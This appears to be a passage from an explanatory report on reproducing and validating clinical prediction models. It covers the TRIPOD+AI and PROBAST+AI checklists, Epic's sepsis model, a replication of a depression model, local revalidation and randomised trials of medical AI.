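The Viewpoint also proposed that machine learning researchers follow medical reporting guidelines. The guideline for prediction models, TRIPOD, dates from 2015 and dealt mainly with regression. *TRIPOD+AI statement*, by Collins, Moons and colleagues, replaced it in April 2024. Beam sat on the steering group and Ghassemi is a co-author. Collins and Moons had already announced the project in April 2019, in a commentary that Beam and colleagues cite, so the Viewpoint did not prompt it. The steering group drafted 65 possible items, drawing partly on the audit by McDermott and colleagues, and asked researchers, doctors, editors and others to rate them in two rounds of surveys. A meeting in July 2022 settled the final list of 27 main items.

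Four entries bear directly on reproducibility:

- 12c: authors specify the type of model, every step in building it, any tuning of hyperparameters and the method of internal validation.
- 18e: they give details of whether the study data are available.
- 18f: they do the same for the analysis code, which includes the code for cleaning the data.
- 22: they describe the full model in enough detail for others to make predictions for new patients, and state any restrictions on its use. A formula, a program or an online interface would do.

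If the paper on the walking model had followed item 12c, Zhang and colleagues might not have had to guess at the model's hyperparameters. Other items cover the gaps that Johnson and colleagues found, such as which patients were eligible and why any were excluded. But a paper could satisfy the eligibility item with a phrase as loose as "excluded patients missing data", and item 12c doesn't mention random seeds or software versions.

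Items 18e and 18f require researchers to state whether their data and code are available, but not to share them. The Google team could have complied without releasing anything. Collins and colleagues call open science crucial and urge researchers to share, but their checklist sets only a minimum for reporting. It does not assess quality, which is the purpose of a separate tool, PROBAST+AI.

Full reporting can still expose a bad study. IEEE Spectrum describes a review of 415 models for detecting or predicting covid-19 from chest scans, of which only 62 passed two earlier checklists of quality and reporting. Sixteen of those 62 used scans of children's lungs as healthy examples and scans of adults' lungs as covid cases, and their authors did not disclose this. Such a model may learn to tell children from adults. If the authors had stated where the scans came from, as TRIPOD+AI requires, a reviewer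 could have seen the problem without the code.

However, checklists work only if people use them. Collins and colleagues cite a long list of reviews, many published well after 2015, which found that studies of prediction models still left out key details. They want journals to require a completed checklist with every submission and to enforce that requirement.

TRIPOD+AI also gives little guidance on the newest models. Its developers did not consider large language models while drafting it and aimed it mainly at models that do not generate text or images, though they think many of its principles carry over. A hospital team testing a company's language model may know nothing about its training, so the team can report little under item 12c. No item calls for the exact instructions the team gave the model or the number of times it asked each question.

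## Testing on new patients, and the standards Beam helped to write

Even with complete data, code and instructions, a hospital can reproduce a model's published results exactly and then find that most of the model's alarms are false for its own patients. A reproduction repeats the test on the original patients, who may be quite different.

### How a reproducible model can fail elsewhere

Suppose a model raises an alarm for 80 per cent of patients who have a disease (its sensitivity) and raises no alarm for 90 per cent of those who do not (its specificity). Its developers tested it in an intensive care unit where 20 per cent of patients had the disease. Another hospital uses it on general wards, where 2 per cent have it.

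| Per 1,000 patients | Intensive care | General wards |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| True alarms (80% of them) | 160 | 16 |
| Patients without the disease | 800 | 980 |
| False alarms (10% of them) | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 160 / 240 = 67% | 16 / 114 = 14% |

In general, if a share p of the patients have the disease:

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

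A team that reran the code on the intensive care records would get 67 per cent every time, but it would learn nothing about the wards, where staff would face about six false alarms for every true one. The AUC would not reveal this problem either, because it depends on sensitivity and specificity but not on how common the disease is.

The example assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places. Often they change as well.

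### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems sells software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released a model for predicting sepsis, a type of logistic regression, which hundreds of hospitals adopted. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh and colleagues then tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan's university hospital and found an AUC of 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

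Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model flagged 6,971 stays, but only 843 of them, or 12 per cent, involved sepsis, and it missed the other 1,709 cases. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics in most of the 843. The model found just 183 cases that they had not treated in time, or one for every 38 stays it flagged.

Singh attributes the gap between the two AUCs to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis doctors would recognise and when. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and ignored scores from after a doctor had intervened. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong given its definition of sepsis, and anyone who reran it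 would presumably have got the same figures.

According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that the Michigan team had tested a hypothetical set-up, without the usual tuning and with a low alarm threshold. But the threshold was within Epic's recommended range, and it could not have caused the low AUC, which does not depend on any threshold. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms and missed even more patients. The complaint about tuning is more serious, because a model adjusted to Michigan's patients might have done better.

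In 2022 Epic released a replacement for its sepsis model that each hospital can tune on its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had tuned it. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, roughly in line with Epic's reported 0.83 to 0.86, and it outperformed the old model at every site.

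The model still behaved very differently from place to place. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. Between 13 and 26 per cent of alarms were correct. The AUCs also somewhat overstate its performance. The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues had to leave out patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan.

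A model's measured performance also depends on how researchers count its predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the new model had an AUC of 0.86 per hospital stay but only 0.62 per prediction. The model produces a score every 15 minutes, and the per-stay analysis counts sepsis as detected if any score crosses the threshold before it sets in. A doctor looking at a single score is closer to the per-prediction analysis, in which there were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

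A hospital cannot predict from its sepsis rate alone how well such a model will perform. In the worked example, alarms were more reliable where the disease was more common. Yet across nine hospitals, Epic's original model did worse where sepsis was more common and patients had more illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This may be because sepsis is harder to tell apart from a very sick patient's other problems.

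### A successful replication

A study of depression in young adults held up much better. In 2018 a British team used general practitioners' records to predict which people aged 15 to 24 would be diagnosed with depression. The team trained separate logistic regressions for younger and older men and women, and reported AUCs of about 0.70 to 0.72. For *Replicability and reproducibility of predictive models for diagnosis of depression* (2023), Nickson, Singmann and colleagues obtained later records from the same database, with 107,043 new cases of depression and twice as many people without it.

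They used these records to replicate the whole study and to validate the original models externally. On both tests, they judged the original work "largely reproducible and replicable". More complex methods, such as random forests, did no better than logistic regression.

The choice of predictors was much less stable than the accuracy. Both teams started with 54 candidates, dropped the rarest and then used an automatic procedure to remove those that added little. Anxiety, low mood, bereavement and headache remained in the models for all four groups in both studies, but asthma remained in only three of the eight models. A doctor could therefore have some confidence in the models' overall accuracy but should not treat the predictors as warning signs.

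This was a fairly easy test, because the new patients came from the same country and database, and Nickson and colleagues tried to match the original inclusion rules. Even so, they had to ask the original team for the medical codes that defined each predictor, because the article did not list them. The data also contained one person with depression for every two without, a far higher proportion than a doctor would see in practice. As the worked example shows, readers cannot tell from an AUC based on such data how many alarms would be right in a real clinic.

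### Why no model stays validated

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that passing external validation once does not establish that a model is safe to use. They say its performance will vary because patients and measurement methods differ between hospitals and change over time.

A model's accuracy can vary widely between places. Researchers tested one model for predicting death from covid-19 on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. From the results, statisticians expected its AUC in a new place to lie between 0.63 and 0.87. A model can also score well by detecting differences in equipment rather than disease. One that detected hip fractures on X-rays had an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients matched for age, sex, weight, scanner and the priority of the X-ray, the AUC fell to 0.52, barely better than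 guessing.

EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated deaths in a study covering 2001 to 2011 in Great Britain and Ireland. At the start, it predicted that 5.6 per cent of patients would die in hospital, and 4.1 per cent did. By the end, it predicted 7.6 per cent, and 2.8 per cent died. Its AUC, which measures discrimination, showed no steady decline, so anyone who checked only that would have missed the problem.

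Using a model can also distort later tests of it. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if an alarm leads to treatment that prevents the predicted event, the correct prediction will look like a mistake. Wong and colleagues describe the opposite risk. Their definition of sepsis required doctors to have taken a culture and given antibiotics, so an alarm that prompts a doctor to do both can help to get the patient recorded as having sepsis, which makes the alarm look correct. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model came into use, which suggests that the effect was small.

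In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) propose that every hospital test a model before using it and keep testing it afterwards. The hospital would first try the model on its old records. It would then run the model silently, recording predictions without showing them to doctors, and compare them with what happened to the patients. If necessary, it would tune the model on those data before switching it on. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) also argue for local evaluation in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*.

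Small hospitals may not have enough patients for this testing. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 patients with the outcome. If 2 per cent of patients develop it, each round of testing needs 5,000 to 10,000 patients. By the time a small hospital has collected data on that many, its patients or equipment may have changed, so it will have to rely partly on results from elsewhere.

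So the Viewpoint's call to replicate a model before using it still makes sense, but as a first test. A hospital doesn't need to test a model locally if its results don't hold up anywhere else, but it still has to test one whose results do. Local tuning complicates replication further, because each hospital ends up with its own parameters and there is no longer a single model to replicate. Other hospitals can still repeat the training and tuning procedure and see whether it works for them.

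### PROBAST+AI

A hospital choosing a model also has to judge whether to trust the published tests. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides a tool for this. It updates PROBAST, from 2019, and covers both traditional regression and machine learning.

PROBAST+AI's main innovation is to separate the development of a model from its evaluation. Developers build a model once, but others can evaluate it many times, and either step can go wrong without the other. Whether a score can be trusted depends on how carefully the model was evaluated, however well or badly it was built. PROBAST+AI therefore rates the "quality" of development and the "risk of bias" of evaluation, meaning the risk that the reported performance is systematically too high or too low.

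There are 16 questions about development and 18 about evaluation, in four domains:

- Participants and data sources: for example, whether the choice of patients produced a representative dataset.
- Predictors: for example, whether the information would be available when a doctor used the model.
- Outcome: for example, whether the researchers defined the outcome appropriately and in the same way for everyone.
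- Analysis: for example, whether there were enough patients and how the researchers handled missing data.

The questions in the first three domains are the same for development and evaluation. The assessor answers each on a scale from yes to no, or records that there is no information, and then rates each domain low, high or unclear. A single "no" does not automatically mean a study is judged poor. The assessor also judges whether the patients, predictors and outcome match the intended use. Epic's use of billing codes and doctors' actions to define sepsis would have raised concerns in the outcome domain, even if the rest of its analysis was sound.

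Moons and colleagues define data leakage as the accidental use of development data in evaluation, which usually makes a model look better than it is. If researchers split their data into training and test sets, the assessor has to look for evidence that they avoided leakage. If they used cross-validation or bootstrapping, they should have repeated every model-building step in each round. Another question covers the mistake in the premature-birth studies. If researchers evened out the numbers of patients with and without the outcome, they should have tested the model on data without that correction.

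None of the 34 questions is about whether other researchers can get the data and code, or whether anyone has reproduced the result. A model can get a low risk-of-bias rating without external validation if its developers used a large dataset and sound internal validation, and the other domains raise no concerns. This is more lenient than the Viewpoint, but the tool is for judging whether a performance estimate is believable, not whether a hospital should use the model.

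PROBAST+AI is weak evidence of what Beam thinks. He and Ghassemi are two of its 28 authors, but neither belonged to the ten-person group that ran the project. That group put its draft questions through three survey rounds, each with about 100 to 140 respondents, and then a 26-person meeting. The Viewpoint, which has three authors and lists Beam first, is a much better guide to his opinions.

### Beam's doubts about precision medicine

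Later in 2020, Beam was eighth of 12 authors on another opinion piece, *Time to reality check the promises of machine learning-powered precision medicine* (Wilkinson, Arnold and colleagues, 2020). It examines the popular claims that machine learning will diagnose disease with unprecedented accuracy and that it will find the best treatment for each individual.

Wilkinson and colleagues accept that machine learning could improve diagnosis but think that few researchers have shown it does. They cite a review of 82 studies that compared deep learning with health professionals on medical images. Only 20 of the studies tested their model on outside patients. They also mention a Google model for detecting diabetic eye disease that performed poorly in badly lit clinics in Thailand.

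They are more pessimistic about individual treatment. A prediction model estimates what will happen to a patient, whereas a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what would happen under each option. Hospital records contain only the treatment the patient received and what followed. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, a model may correctly learn that people on the drug die more often, which would help predict deaths. Taking that pattern as advice to stop giving the drug would be disastrous, and more data of the same kind would not fix the problem.

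Chance is another limit. Someone who knows everything about a pair of fair dice can calculate that the chance of a double six is 1 in 36 (the article mistakenly gives 1 in 32) but cannot predict the next roll. Wilkinson and colleagues think the same is true of most illness, so they suggest looking for groups of patients who respond well to a treatment.

These arguments help explain why the Viewpoint calls better outcomes for patients "the most important test" and says there is "likely no substitute" for randomised trials. If chance decides which patients get AI-assisted care, the sickest will not systematically end up in one group. But Wilkinson and colleagues reject the common belief that only experiments can establish cause and effect. Researchers can sometimes estimate a treatment's effect from ordinary records if they make strong assumptions and use outside knowledge. The two articles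 are compatible, though the later one is more open to evidence that doesn't come from trials.

Beam's more recent work has moved beyond clinical prediction to an AI system that proposes hypotheses and tests them in experiments. He also hosts the podcast NEJM AI Grand Rounds with Manrai. Its notice for the episode *Can AI Accelerate Science* (2025) credits him, in the podcast's words rather than his own, with building tools "to evaluate safety, not just performance".

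### What trials have measured

The Viewpoint was right that evidence of benefit was scarce in 2020. Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, discuss the only seven completed trials that the commentator Eric Topol had found that year. Five concerned endoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to examine the inside of the body, and six took place in four Chinese hospitals.

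Most of these trials measured how well doctors worked, not whether patients became healthier. Some systems pointed out possible polyps, and others prompted doctors to slow down and avoid blind spots. Finding more small growths might prevent cancer, but it might also lead to unnecessary surgery. A trial of early warnings of low blood pressure during operations came closer to measuring health. Only one trial compared AI directly with doctors. The program diagnosed childhood cataracts less accurately than senior consultants did, although an earlier study of old cases had favoured the AI.

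Genin and Grote agree that randomisation is necessary but argue that it does not protect a trial from everything that happens afterwards. Most of the seven trials had many patients but only four to eight doctors. Suppose a trial has three senior and three junior doctors, and three of the six are chosen at random to get the AI. Two of the 20 possible choices put all the senior doctors on the same side, so the chance of this is 1 in 10. The trial would then mix up the effect of the AI with the effect of experience.

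Experience can also change how doctors use the AI. In a study of skin cancer diagnosis that Genin and Grote describe, less experienced doctors tended to accept the AI's advice even when they had been confident of a different answer, and they benefited considerably. Experienced doctors gained little, and when they gave up a diagnosis they had been sure of, the AI tended to mislead them. A trial with mostly junior doctors would therefore make the AI look more useful than it would be to a senior team.

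Doctors who know they are in a comparison may also try harder. Genin and Grote call this the John Henry effect, after the railway worker of American folklore who beat a steam drill and died of the effort. One endoscopy trial tried to prevent it by giving the comparison group a sham AI, so that doctors could not tell whether the AI they were using was real. The sham makes the comparison fairer, but doctors may still behave differently when they are not being studied.

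These problems call for better trials, with more doctors and outcomes that matter to patients. They do not weaken the case for running trials, because without trials a hospital can know that a model predicts well and still not know whether it helps. A 2022 randomised study that Wong and colleagues cite looked at whether an early warning system for sepsis got antibiotics to emergency patients sooner. Faster treatment may well save lives, but researchers have to count deaths to find out. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using Epic's new sepsis model. Wong and colleagues did not measure its effect on deaths, and they call for research that does.
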